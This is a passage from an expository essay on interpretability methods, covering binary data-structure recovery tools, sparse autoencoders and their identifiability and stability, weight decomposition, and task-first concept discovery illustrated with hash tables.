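The study does not show that neuroscience cannot work. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, that newer methods might do better than the well-established ones they used, and that starting up three games uses only some of the chip's functions. They also knew from the start how the chip works, so the study compares the methods' output with a textbook. Some of the clues in that output were decent, but they did not test what a team that had never heard of a processor could learn by following them up for ten years.

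Still, missing data cannot explain the result, because the researchers had the full wiring diagram and could record or disturb any transistor they liked. They also started with concepts from neuroscience, which led them to look for tuned cells and regional rhythms, and they found both. Researchers who borrow concepts from another kind of system can find plenty that fits those concepts and still miss the instructions and adders.

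More recordings of the same kind would probably have added little, but a different kind might have added a lot. Jonas and Kording say that the damage experiments would have meant far more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing. Suppose the chip only adds, alternating between 2 + 1 and 3 + 1. In binary, the first sum is 10 + 01 = 11, which needs no carry, and the second is 11 + 01 = 100, which does. The transistors that handle the carry should be among those that behave differently in the two sums. But to design this experiment, one has to suspect that the chip adds in binary.

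Theory is therefore prominent among the study's remedies. Jonas and Kording write that simply knowing that processors contain adders would have let them search for adders. They expect that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once somebody had a way to propose it. They also hope for methods that look explicitly for hierarchies, or that combine data from several processors.

### Recovering data structures from program memory

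Security analysts regularly face a milder version of Green's problem. They have a working program but not its source code. The programmer's names are gone, and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has turned organised records into anonymous bytes. Several research groups have built tools that recover the organisation, and these tools worked much better than the methods used on the chip.

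Laika, a tool that Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues presented in *Digging For Data Structures* (2008), needs only a snapshot of a program's memory. It is based on the observation that programs contain many copies of a few templates. Every entry in the shop's hash table, for example, might be a record with three fields: an article number, the address of the article's name, and the address of the next entry in the same bucket. An address stored in memory like this is called a pointer.

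Laika first replaces each memory word, a unit of 4 or 8 bytes, with one of four labels. A word is an address if its value points into the program's working memory, and otherwise it is text, zero or other data. An entry in the shop's table becomes "data, address, address", or "data, address, zero" if it is the last in its bucket. This step removes much of the garbling, because all entries look alike whatever they contain and wherever they are. Laika then assumes that an object begins wherever some pointer leads, and that it ends no later than the next object begins. Finally it sorts the objects into classes by looking for the arrangement with the highest value of

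P(memory | classes, objects) × P(objects | classes) × P(classes).

The first factor is high when the labels in memory match the class templates. The second is 0 if two objects overlap and 1 otherwise. The third falls with every additional class, which keeps Laika from giving each object its own class. As the classes become clearer, Laika replaces the label "address" with more specific ones, such as "address of an object in class 3", and uses these to improve the sorting.

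The balance between the factors can lead to odd results. Cozzie and colleagues describe a tree whose leaves contain zeros where the other nodes contain pointers. With ten objects, Laika would keep them all in one class, but with a hundred it would probably create two, because the better match would outweigh the penalty for adding a class. For the same reason, it might split the entries of a large hash table into those that have a successor and those that don't, though a programmer would consider them the same.

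Cozzie and colleagues tested Laika on seven programs. Two objects that Laika put in the same class had the same type 68% of the time on average, and it put two objects of the same type together 65% of the time. It did best on the smallest program, with 87% and 100%, and poorly on the largest, with 52% and 49%. Objects in use filled only 45% of the space Laika had to examine, and only 30% of objects contained a pointer, so Laika had to sort the rest almost entirely by what pointed to them. When the researchers supplied the true sizes and positions of the objects, the averages rose to 80% and 70%.

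Even these rough classes were good enough to recognise malicious software. Laika examined the memory of two programs together and measured how often objects from both ended up in the same class. It made no mistakes in a small test with three botnet programs, which criminals use to control other people's computers. It could do this despite getting many of the structures wrong, because it tends to make the same errors on the same kind of data. People can therefore use the detector without learning what any of the structures are for.

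*Automatic Reverse Engineering of Data Structures from Binary Execution* (Lin, Zhang and Xu, 2010) presents REWARDS, a tool that traces a program's data from instruction to instruction as the program runs. It relies on the program's calls to functions whose behaviour is publicly documented. For example, when a program requests its process number from the operating system, REWARDS labels the result "process number" and applies that label everywhere the program copies it. REWARDS also works backwards. If a program copies a value from A to B and later passes B to a function that accepts only text, both A and B must hold text.

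The same memory location can hold a price now and part of a name a moment later. REWARDS therefore records when each variable came into existence, and passes a label on only if the variable is still the same one. It groups larger objects by the instruction that created them and the chain of function calls that led there, instead of by their addresses. Benson-Tilsen's point about shifting addresses loses much of its force against an investigator who can see the instructions as well as the memory. (Benson-Tilsen considers a version in which the investigator can also observe the processor, as a closer match to research on neural networks, and still expects it to be very hard.)

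Lin and colleagues checked REWARDS's results against the source code of ten standard Linux programs. REWARDS was correct for 97% of the temporary variables inside functions, over 85% of the global variables, and all the objects that the programs created as they ran. These figures cover only data that the programs used during the test, and they are not comparable with Laika's, which measure something else on other programs. The method also made programs run thousands of times slower than normal.

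In their 2011 paper *Howard*, Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos objected that Laika doesn't recover the individual fields of a record. They also objected that REWARDS can identify only data that come into contact with a known function, which they considered a very small part of the whole. Their tool, Howard, classifies data by how a program uses it in memory. If the program treats something like an array, a row of items of the same kind, Howard classifies it as an array.

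To do this, Howard runs the program in an emulator on inputs that another tool chooses to exercise as much of the code as possible. It logs each function call and, for each address the program uses, the address the program calculated it from. Suppose the program starts from address A and reads the 4 bytes at A + 4. Those bytes could be the second field of a record, the second number in an array, or a value that one function has passed to another. Howard distinguishes these cases by the kind of address A is and the rest of the access pattern. A loop that steps through memory suggests an array, but programs also copy records word by word, which looks the same. When the evidence conflicts, Howard therefore defaults to a record with different fields over an array of plain numbers.

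Slowinska and colleagues report that Howard recovers most data structures in programs built with a common compiler, and that it is significantly more accurate than earlier methods. They also describe an unavoidable limit. If a program stores two numbers as one record but always accesses them separately, nothing in its behaviour connects them, so Howard will report two unrelated variables.

A later tool, MemPick (2013), works at a higher level and matches what it finds against a catalogue of lists and trees.

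| Tool | What it observes | Concepts its designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Laika | A snapshot of memory | Pointer, text, object, record of fixed size, array |
| REWARDS | The instructions of one run | The documented types and meanings of values in known functions and instructions |
| Howard | Memory accesses over many runs | Function call, starting address, field, array, loop |
| MemPick | Links between objects | A catalogue of lists and trees |

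### Structures outside the catalogue

The tools succeed because their designers already had the right intermediate concepts, such as pointers and records, so the tools did not have to discover them in the data. Cozzie and colleagues justify their choice by noting that almost every programming textbook teaches the same habits of organisation, though they leave open whether complex systems could be built in another way. The methods used on the chip were not given equivalent concepts, such as registers or instructions, to look for.

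Suppose Green used these tools, but none of their designers had heard of hash tables. Laika could still find a large class of similar records and a row of pointers leading to them. Howard could work out the fields of each record, and REWARDS could label the names as text once the program displayed them. A catalogue of lists would show that the records form short chains. Green would then know that each of eight pointers in a row leads to a chain of records, and that each record has a number, a name and a link to the next. None of the tools would report the rule that sends 12 and 20 to the same chain.

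But Green could now ask why 12 and 20 are in the same chain and 5 is in another. That question is close to the right one, and a few dozen examples might be enough for Green to think of remainders. Here the commenter who brought up Darwin is right that intermediate concepts make the final idea easier to reach. Benson-Tilsen could answer that the most valuable of these concepts came from people who had programmed computers, and that the search for patterns only applied them.

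The tools do less well when the unfamiliar part is at a lower level. Suppose each record in a program stores the distance to the next record instead of its address. If one record begins at address 100,000 and the next at 100,320, the first contains the number 320. Laika checks whether 320 is an address in the program's working memory, finds that it isn't, and labels it as data. Without pointers, Laika may also fail to detect where the records begin. Howard tracks the program as it starts from 100,000 and accesses something 320 bytes further on, so it might well treat both records as parts of one larger record. REWARDS would come closest to the truth, because it labels a number as an offset when the program adds it to a pointer.

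The three tools fail in different ways here, and two of the failures would be easy to overlook. "Data" sounds like a finding, and one big record is a familiar concept that fits badly. An empty report is easier to recognise as a failure. Cozzie and colleagues note that a program could hide all its data structures from Laika by combining every byte with the same constant. Laika would then find nothing, which they would treat as suspicious because a complex program without any data structures is hard to believe. The investigator would know that the catalogue had failed, but not what to add to it.

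## Letting a neural network's activations suggest their own units

Nobody has a catalogue for neural networks like the ones the memory tools relied on, so researchers have tried to derive one from the activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of directions without human labels. It still rests on assumptions about what a unit is, and different assumptions can yield different units from the same activations.

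### How a sparse autoencoder works

The basic assumption is that a network represents many more features than it has neurons, but that any one input contains only a few of them. A headline about a tennis final, for example, involves tennis and victory but probably not bleach or the Byzantine Empire. The idea predates language models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse code for images, which builds each picture from a few elements, could account for the responses of certain cells in the visual cortex. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders directly to that line of work.

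Let h stand for the activations at one layer. The autoencoder approximates them as

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.

Here b is a bias, a list of numbers that is the same for every input. Each d is a learned direction, and each a is that direction's strength in the current input. Strengths are never negative, and almost all are zero for any one input. The autoencoder computes each strength the way a neuron computes its output, with a constant added to the weighted sum. A unit is a direction together with the rule for computing its strength.

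Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (4, 5), the bias is (1, 1), and the list contains the directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A strength of 5 on the first direction gives (1 + 3, 1 + 4) = (4, 5), which is exactly right. Strengths of 3 and 4 on the other two directions also give (4, 5). To choose between such solutions, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second grows with the total strength. With λ = 0.1, the solution with one active unit has a loss of 0.5 and the solution with two has a loss of 0.7, so training moves towards the one-unit solution. A popular variant called TopK omits the second term and instead keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero.

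In practice the lists are long. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 units on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. On average, only about 35 to 44 units were active on a token, however long the list was.

Sparsity can also produce units that the network doesn't need. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six units can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A list of nine units can have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The nine units contain no more information than the six, but they make the description sparser. An investigator who found a "blue square" unit might wrongly conclude that the network treats blue squares as a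 category of their own.

### Naming the units

Training produces thousands of units identified only by number. The usual way to name one is to collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts for each unit and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the unit, and asked it to guess which ones did. The unit's score was the share of correct guesses.

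The description at this step has to use existing words, so a unit scores high only if those words are enough to pick out the right inputs. For example, a unit trained on the memory of Green's computer might be active exactly when two keys land in the same bucket. Someone without the concept of a bucket would see those moments as unrelated. The unit would get a low score, and a researcher who kept only high-scoring units would discard the most useful one on the list. A familiar phrase that fits most of the examples can also mislead, as the first-letter study showed.

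Some methods restrict the names even further. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It then uses CLIP's representations of a large fixed vocabulary to choose each unit's name from that vocabulary, whatever the unit stands for.

A method without an autoencoder has a similar dependence. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) recorded only whether each activation was positive or negative. The method started from a seed token such as "France", which supplied the label, then found the tokens with the most similar pattern of signs and sorted them into groups, such as capitals and neighbouring countries. This gave 422,645 concepts at one layer of the language model Gemma 3-4B and 81,006 at one layer of another, Mistral 7B. Most groups were easy to detect in tests against random tokens, but the number of concepts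 depends on the rule for what counts as a group. The paper merged groups only if they overlapped by at least 90%, and a lower threshold would have given fewer concepts.

Researchers can also leave a unit unnamed. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs, so the set that activates a unit is already a concept, whether or not a word for it exists. This keeps unfamiliar units in the analysis, but a set of ten thousand inputs is not yet an idea that a person can use.

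### Why perfect data may not settle the units

Even unlimited data may not be enough to determine which units are right. A description is identifiable if the available data could single it out from the other candidates, and identifiability can fail in very simple cases.

Suppose two hidden causes, s₁ and s₂, vary independently, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint probability density is

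p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

It depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the centre, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by any angle θ:

u₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ
u₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Both new variables have variance cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, which makes them independent because they are jointly Gaussian. So u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as s₁ and s₂. If an instrument records some linear mixture of s₁ and s₂, a different linear mixture of u₁ and u₂ explains the recordings equally well.

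If the causes are a room's warmth and loudness, a 45° rotation replaces them with "warm plus loud" and "loud minus warm", apart from a scale factor. No amount of data of this kind can be used to tell which pair is the real one. The unnamed variables in the pendulum experiments were ambiguous in the same way.

The ambiguity disappears if each cause is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability. The samples then lie on the four corners of a square. After a rotation by 45°, exactly one of u₁ and u₂ is 0, so they are not independent. Anyone who knows that the causes are independent can therefore recover the original axes, apart from their order and signs. For linear mixtures, this works whenever at most one cause is Gaussian.

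It stops working when the mixture can be any non-linear function. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general impossibility result for unsupervised disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate causes behind data without labels. For any two or more independent causes with continuous distributions, infinitely many other sets of variables have exactly the same joint distribution, with each new variable depending on all the old ones. The proof reuses the round cloud by stretching and squeezing each cause until it is Gaussian, rotating the cloud, and then undoing the stretching and squeezing. The observations are compatible with every one of these sets, so a method that finds the original causes must use something besides the observations.

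The extra information needed to identify the causes can be labels for some examples, a record of what changes when someone intervenes on a cause, or a restriction on how the causes combine. Sparse autoencoders use a restriction, which is that only a few causes are active at a time. If only one of two causes is active at a time, the samples form a cross instead of a round cloud, and the arms of the cross lie along the causes' axes. With rotated axes, describing each of those points would take two numbers instead of one.

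Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a strong version of this idea. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other list of M directions can describe every input using only K at a time. A shorter list would need at least 2K directions for some inputs.

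One illustration is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word keeps descriptions short until the person wants to mention a tree standing alone and has to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree". If trees and sidewalks occur in enough combinations, separate words are better.

The theorem is conditional, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg point out that it doesn't prove that real networks have such features. The requirement for varied combinations matters because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a method that only reconstructs activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together unless it makes further assumptions. Even when a unique best list exists, training may not find it, because the training objective has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve) and the starting point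 influences which one training reaches.

Philosophers and mathematicians had already argued that data alone cannot determine which groupings are natural. In 1955 Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two statements make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The date in its definition is not a good reason to reject "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

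Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows that any two distinct things are equally similar if similarity is the number of properties they share and every possible grouping counts as a property. Among two swans and a duckling, for example, any two birds belong together to exactly two groups, the pair and the whole trio, so a swan is as similar to the duckling as to the other swan. The swans are more alike only if some properties get more weight than others. With a sparse autoencoder, the choice of directions and sparsity supplies some of this weighting, and the language model that writes the labels supplies more.

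### Changing the seed and the length of the list

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the right units when a sparse answer is known to exist. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of units and level of sparsity.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, usually considered a reasonably good reconstruction. But one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some directions were far more common than others, which is more realistic, the four types each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. So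 a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the units are right, and the rarest units are the most likely to be missing.

Nobody has the true list of units for a real network, but one can check whether two autoencoder training runs find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same texts in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They matched the units from the two runs one to one and compared each matched pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a unit as shared if it scored at least 0.7 both for its direction and for the weights that detect it.

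The two lists of 32,768 units for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their units. The two lists of 131,072 units for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even with seven more autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the units in one list had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched units were interpretable. Shared units had better descriptions on average, but one unit without a good match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. A single training run therefore misses understandable units that another run would find. Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activation strength agreed more than TopK ones did, but TopK did much better on the artificial data, so stability is evidently not the same as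 accuracy.

Changing the length of the list has a similar effect. Leask and colleagues added units one at a time from a longer GPT-2 list to a shorter one. Units with no close match in the shorter list, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction, so the shorter list was incomplete. The other units in the longer list were often finer or combined versions of units in the shorter one.

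Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of the first, as if they were activations. It described each direction with about four units from a new list of 2,304. The new units for the Albert Einstein direction included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the new units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The new units explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but Leask and colleagues still conclude that no list, whatever its length, gives units that are unique, complete and indivisible.

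Peng, Kleinberg and Garg got more encouraging results. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions found with 4,096 units had a match in all five larger autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, the overlap was never above 15% and was mostly zero.

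They also have an explanation for units that seem to break up as lists get longer. Suppose a network has separate features for pets, dogs and cats. A list with room for one unit will have a general pet unit. With room for two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no unit is active for all pets. With room for three, the general unit can return. The experiments contain cases like this, such as a unit for words beginning with *a* that became less accurate as the list grew and then recovered in the longest lists. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg allowed more units to be active in the shorter lists, the dip disappeared, so part of the instability may come from too strict a limit on how many units can be active.

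These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they seem to. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 units, or roughly 2% of the longest list, and this comparison doesn't test the rest. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that common features were more likely to persist, and the most active units in Paulo and Belrose's lists also tended to recur across seeds. The studies used different kinds of model and different criteria for a match, so comparing them directly would be unfair. But together with the artificial data, they suggest that autoencoders find many common features reliably and many rare ones by chance, which is a problem for anyone looking for a concept that a model seldom uses.

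### Random directions and random networks

A unit can be stable and easy to describe without revealing much about what a network learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much an autoencoder's success depends on learning the right units by preventing parts of it from learning. They trained four versions of an autoencoder with 73,728 units on a layer of Gemma-2-2B. The first was trained normally. In the second, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept the directions fixed at random values, and the fourth did the same with the weights that detect each unit.

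| Version | Variance explained | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Detection weights random and fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of autoencoder. In the editing test, the researchers swapped units to make the model place Paris in Japan, for instance, while still saying that people there speak French. Units whose directions stayed close to random did as well as normally trained ones. Their descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for normally trained units.

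Units that stay close to their random starting directions can still learn a good deal, however, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that point. The versions with fixed parts are a cleaner control. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but still better than one would expect of random parts. Fixed random directions even matched normal training, with an accuracy of 0.70, at recognising a concept such as the sentiment of a text from a single unit. Among tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

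In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues used a different control. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Pythia networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The networks ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described 100 units from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which tokens activated each unit.

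In the larger networks, the scores for random weights were often close to those for trained ones, but the gap was wider in smaller networks. When the researchers replaced the tokens' representations with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test did measure something. Random networks may score close to trained ones because text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network passes this structure on.

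Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In random networks, units tended to respond to a single token or a few tokens. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. A unit that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe and would score well, but it may reflect only the input. The range of tokens a unit responds to may therefore be a better guide to the concepts a network learned than how well a phrase describes the unit.

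### Finding concepts one did not think of asking about

Sparse autoencoders have done badly on some practical tasks. In one study of 113 classification problems, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier using an autoencoder's units did no better than one using the original activations. In another study, asking a model to mention a given concept worked better than strengthening a unit. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

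Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these tests miss what the tools are good at. In each of them the researcher starts with a known concept and has to detect it or act on it. There are many other ways to do that, and an autoencoder starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains no more information than the original activations. It is more useful when the concept is the answer, as in the question of which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. A researcher can train an autoencoder on headlines, see which units go with clicks, and only then find out what those units respond to. (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are all among the authors of this defence, so it is not independent of their results on stability.)

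The argument is convincing for the question it addresses, but by "unknown" Peng, Movva and colleagues mean that the researcher cannot specify the relevant concept in advance. The concept may be familiar once the search reveals it. Someone can know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click, just as someone can know about hash tables without knowing how many buckets a particular one has. An autoencoder can pick a useful concept from a vocabulary the investigator already has, but this doesn't settle whether it can add to that vocabulary.

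It could do so by bringing together inputs that no existing idea connects. But a strange collection of inputs is poor evidence of a strange concept. One unit in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's list of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, the robots of the *Transformers* films and Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. Their longest list had separate units for several of these topics, so the shorter list had probably combined them to save space. An investigator who finds a collection that no phrase describes should first check whether it still appears with a new random seed and a longer list. If it does, the investigator still has to work out what connects the inputs, much as Green would have to work out why 12 and 20 share a chain.

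### Decomposing the weights

A pattern in the activations may come from the input text rather than the network's own workings, so in 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed decomposing the network's parameters, chiefly its weights, instead. Their method looks for pieces that add up to the original parameters. It favours simple pieces, and solutions in which the network needs only a few of them to process any one input.

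A small example shows why all these conditions matter. Suppose a layer copies its two inputs to its two outputs. One way to split it is into a piece that copies the first input and a piece that copies the second. Another is into a piece that sends half the sum of the inputs to both outputs, and a piece that sends half their difference to the first output and the negative of that to the second. Given the inputs 6 and 0, the second split's pieces produce (3, 3) and (3, −3), which add up to the correct (6, 0). Both splits reproduce the layer perfectly, and the pieces of one are as simple as those of the other.

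Only the requirement that few pieces be active can decide between the splits, and which split it favors depends on the inputs. If one input is usually zero, the copying pieces are better, because only one of them has to act at a time. If the two inputs are usually equal, the sum and difference pieces are better, because the difference is usually zero and only the sum piece has to act. This is the rotation problem again, now in the weights rather than the activations, and an assumption about sparsity again resolves it.

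A second method, which Bushnaq, Braun and a colleague published later in 2025, splits each table of weights into very simple pieces. It trains a predictor of which pieces an input needs, then weakens the others at random and checks that the output stays the same. This ties the pieces more closely to what the network does, because weakening a piece that the predictor wrongly marked as unnecessary changes the output. The first tests of both methods used small networks whose workings the researchers already knew. The results still depend on which inputs the researchers use and how much change in the output they tolerate, and someone has to decide which pieces belong to the same mechanism. Like an autoencoder's units, the pieces also come without names.

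## Deriving the concepts from the system's task

The tools for program memory, chips and activations all start from recordings. Benson-Tilsen's main advice to Green is to set the recordings aside for a while and do the kind of work the system does. This approach, task-first search, looks for concepts by working out what any good solution to the system's task would need. Because Green knows that the mysterious object is a computer, Green should program another computer to do something demanding, and may well discover the need for a hash table along the way.

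### Learning about a machine without looking at it

Benson-Tilsen returns to the pocket calculator to explain why this could work. Someone who glances at a calculator and later learns addition because other work requires it will understand much of what happens inside the calculator without ever having opened it.

The argument can also be made about the alien computer. Suppose nobody ever works out what it is doing, but people in the year 3000 use a data structure called a J-tree that the alien machine also uses. Some human must have invented it independently. If J-trees are used only in computing, people presumably invented them because they needed them for computing. The explorer can therefore speed up the discovery by trying to make computers useful. The argument assumes that people and aliens who work on similar problems arrive at similar ideas, which researchers try to justify with theories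 of natural abstractions.

Mathematicians also make progress indirectly. For example, ideas from group theory, the study of symmetry, led to a faster way to test whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) have the same structure. Mathematicians probably would not have found those ideas by comparing more and more pairs of graphs.

### How much a hint can give away

Advice to take up a task can be more or less specific. Anyone can follow the very general advice to "do hard things", but it hardly narrows Green's search. A far more specific adviser could tell Green to run a slow calculation on a long list with many duplicates, without ever repeating the calculation for the same item. That task nearly reveals the hash table, but only someone who already knows what hash tables are for would think of setting it. Since nobody knows what the alien structure is for, nobody can set the explorer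 an equally well-chosen task.

Benson-Tilsen recommends something in between, such as programming a computer to be very useful to a large business or a scientific project. An adviser only has to know that the object is a computer to suggest this, so the same advice works for the explorer. It also leaves Green free to decide which problems to solve and how.

A fairly general hint can help a lot because the first speedup saves the most time. If a search would take 1,000 days, a hint that makes it ten times faster saves 900 of them. A second hint that makes it ten times faster again saves only 90 more.

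Nobody has measured whether "make a computer useful" would speed up Green's search tenfold. Programmers invented hash tables within about a decade of the first electronic computers, which gives the advice some support, but many people were programming by then and Green is alone.

### From duplicate items to a hash table

Suppose Green takes the most specific hint. A shop has one million orders from 10,000 towns, and a program has to work out the delivery price for each order. The calculation takes a hundredth of a second and depends only on the town. Running it for every order would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, while running it once per town would take 100 seconds. So Green decides to store each town's price and look it up for later orders from that town.

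Green begins with a plain list and searches it from the top. Once all 10,000 towns are on the list, finding one takes about 5,000 comparisons on average, so the million orders require about five billion. At ten million comparisons per second, the lookups take over eight minutes, about five times as long as calculating the prices.

Green then sorts the list by name. To find a town, the program checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the town, and repeats. With 10,000 towns, each lookup takes about 13 comparisons, since 10,000 lies between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384). But to keep the list sorted, the program has to move all the later entries to make room for each new town. That adds up to about 25 million moves for 10,000 towns and 2.5 billion for 100,000.

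To avoid this, Green could keep a separate list for each first letter. With 26 lists of equal length, a lookup would take about 190 comparisons. But many towns begin with S and few with X, so the lists would be uneven. Green wants many more lists, with the towns spread evenly among them. Assigning each town to a list at random would do this, but the program would have to store each town's assignment, and looking that up is the original problem again.

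The draw therefore has to come out the same way every time for the same town. Green needs a fixed calculation that turns the letters of a name into a list number and scatters the names as if by chance. This is a hash function, and the lists are buckets. (Benson-Tilsen suggests that the closest things to a hash table outside computing are alphabetical indexes and drawing lots, each of which covers only half of the idea.)

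With 10,000 buckets, a lookup takes about 1.5 comparisons on average. One is with the right town. The other 9,999 towns together add about half a comparison, because each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the same bucket and, if it is, is equally likely to come before or after the right town.

| Method | Comparisons per lookup | Comparisons for a million orders |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a list from the top | about 5,000 | about 5 billion |
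| Binary search of a sorted list | about 13 | about 13 million |
| 10,000 buckets | about 1.5 | about 1.5 million |

Green would now also understand details in the recordings that had made no sense, such as the keys stored beside the items and the occasional bursts of copying.

Even with this hint, Green could reasonably stop at the sorted list and never invent the hash table. At ten million comparisons per second, binary search takes 1.3 seconds for the whole job and the buckets take 0.15 seconds, out of a total of more than 100 seconds. The difference matters only with many more towns or much tighter deadlines, which is a good reason to give Green a large and demanding project instead of an exercise.

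### What a system computes and how

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about a system: what it computes and why, what procedure and representation it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. Green's three methods compute the same thing, the stored price for a given town, by different procedures. Each could run on a computer chip or on paper cards.

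Marr thought that researchers had neglected the first question. One of his examples is a cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which the cashier enters the goods shouldn't matter. Paying for the goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These requirements lead to addition, whether the register uses gears or electronics. The person who simulated every transistor in the calculator was working only on the third question.

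Knowing what a system computes narrows down the procedures it could be using, but often leaves several, so the recordings are still needed to choose between them. If the mystery program looks up prices, Green still has to examine the memory to tell a sorted list from a hash table. Researchers have proposed rival procedures even for small neural networks that do group arithmetic.

### Predicting a network's beliefs

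The clearest example of task-first search in neural networks comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Filan interviews two researchers who apply it to AI. Riechers traces the field back to chaos theory, which showed that people can forecast some systems only for a limited time, even when they know the exact laws. Physicists then asked what it takes to predict a sequence as well as possible. Language models are trained on nearly the same task, predicting the next token, so physicists were studying the models' task well before the models existed.

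The theory models the source of a sequence as a hidden Markov process, a system that is always in one of several states. At each step it produces a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a process with three states, labelled here A, B and C. In state A the process produces a 0 and moves to B. In B it produces a 1 and moves to C. In C it produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A. The output endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit.

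An observer who knows these rules but not the current state can keep a belief, which is a list b of the probabilities of the three states. After each token x, the observer updates it by

b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / (bT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, produces x and moves to state j. The symbol **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries of bT⁽ˣ⁾. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

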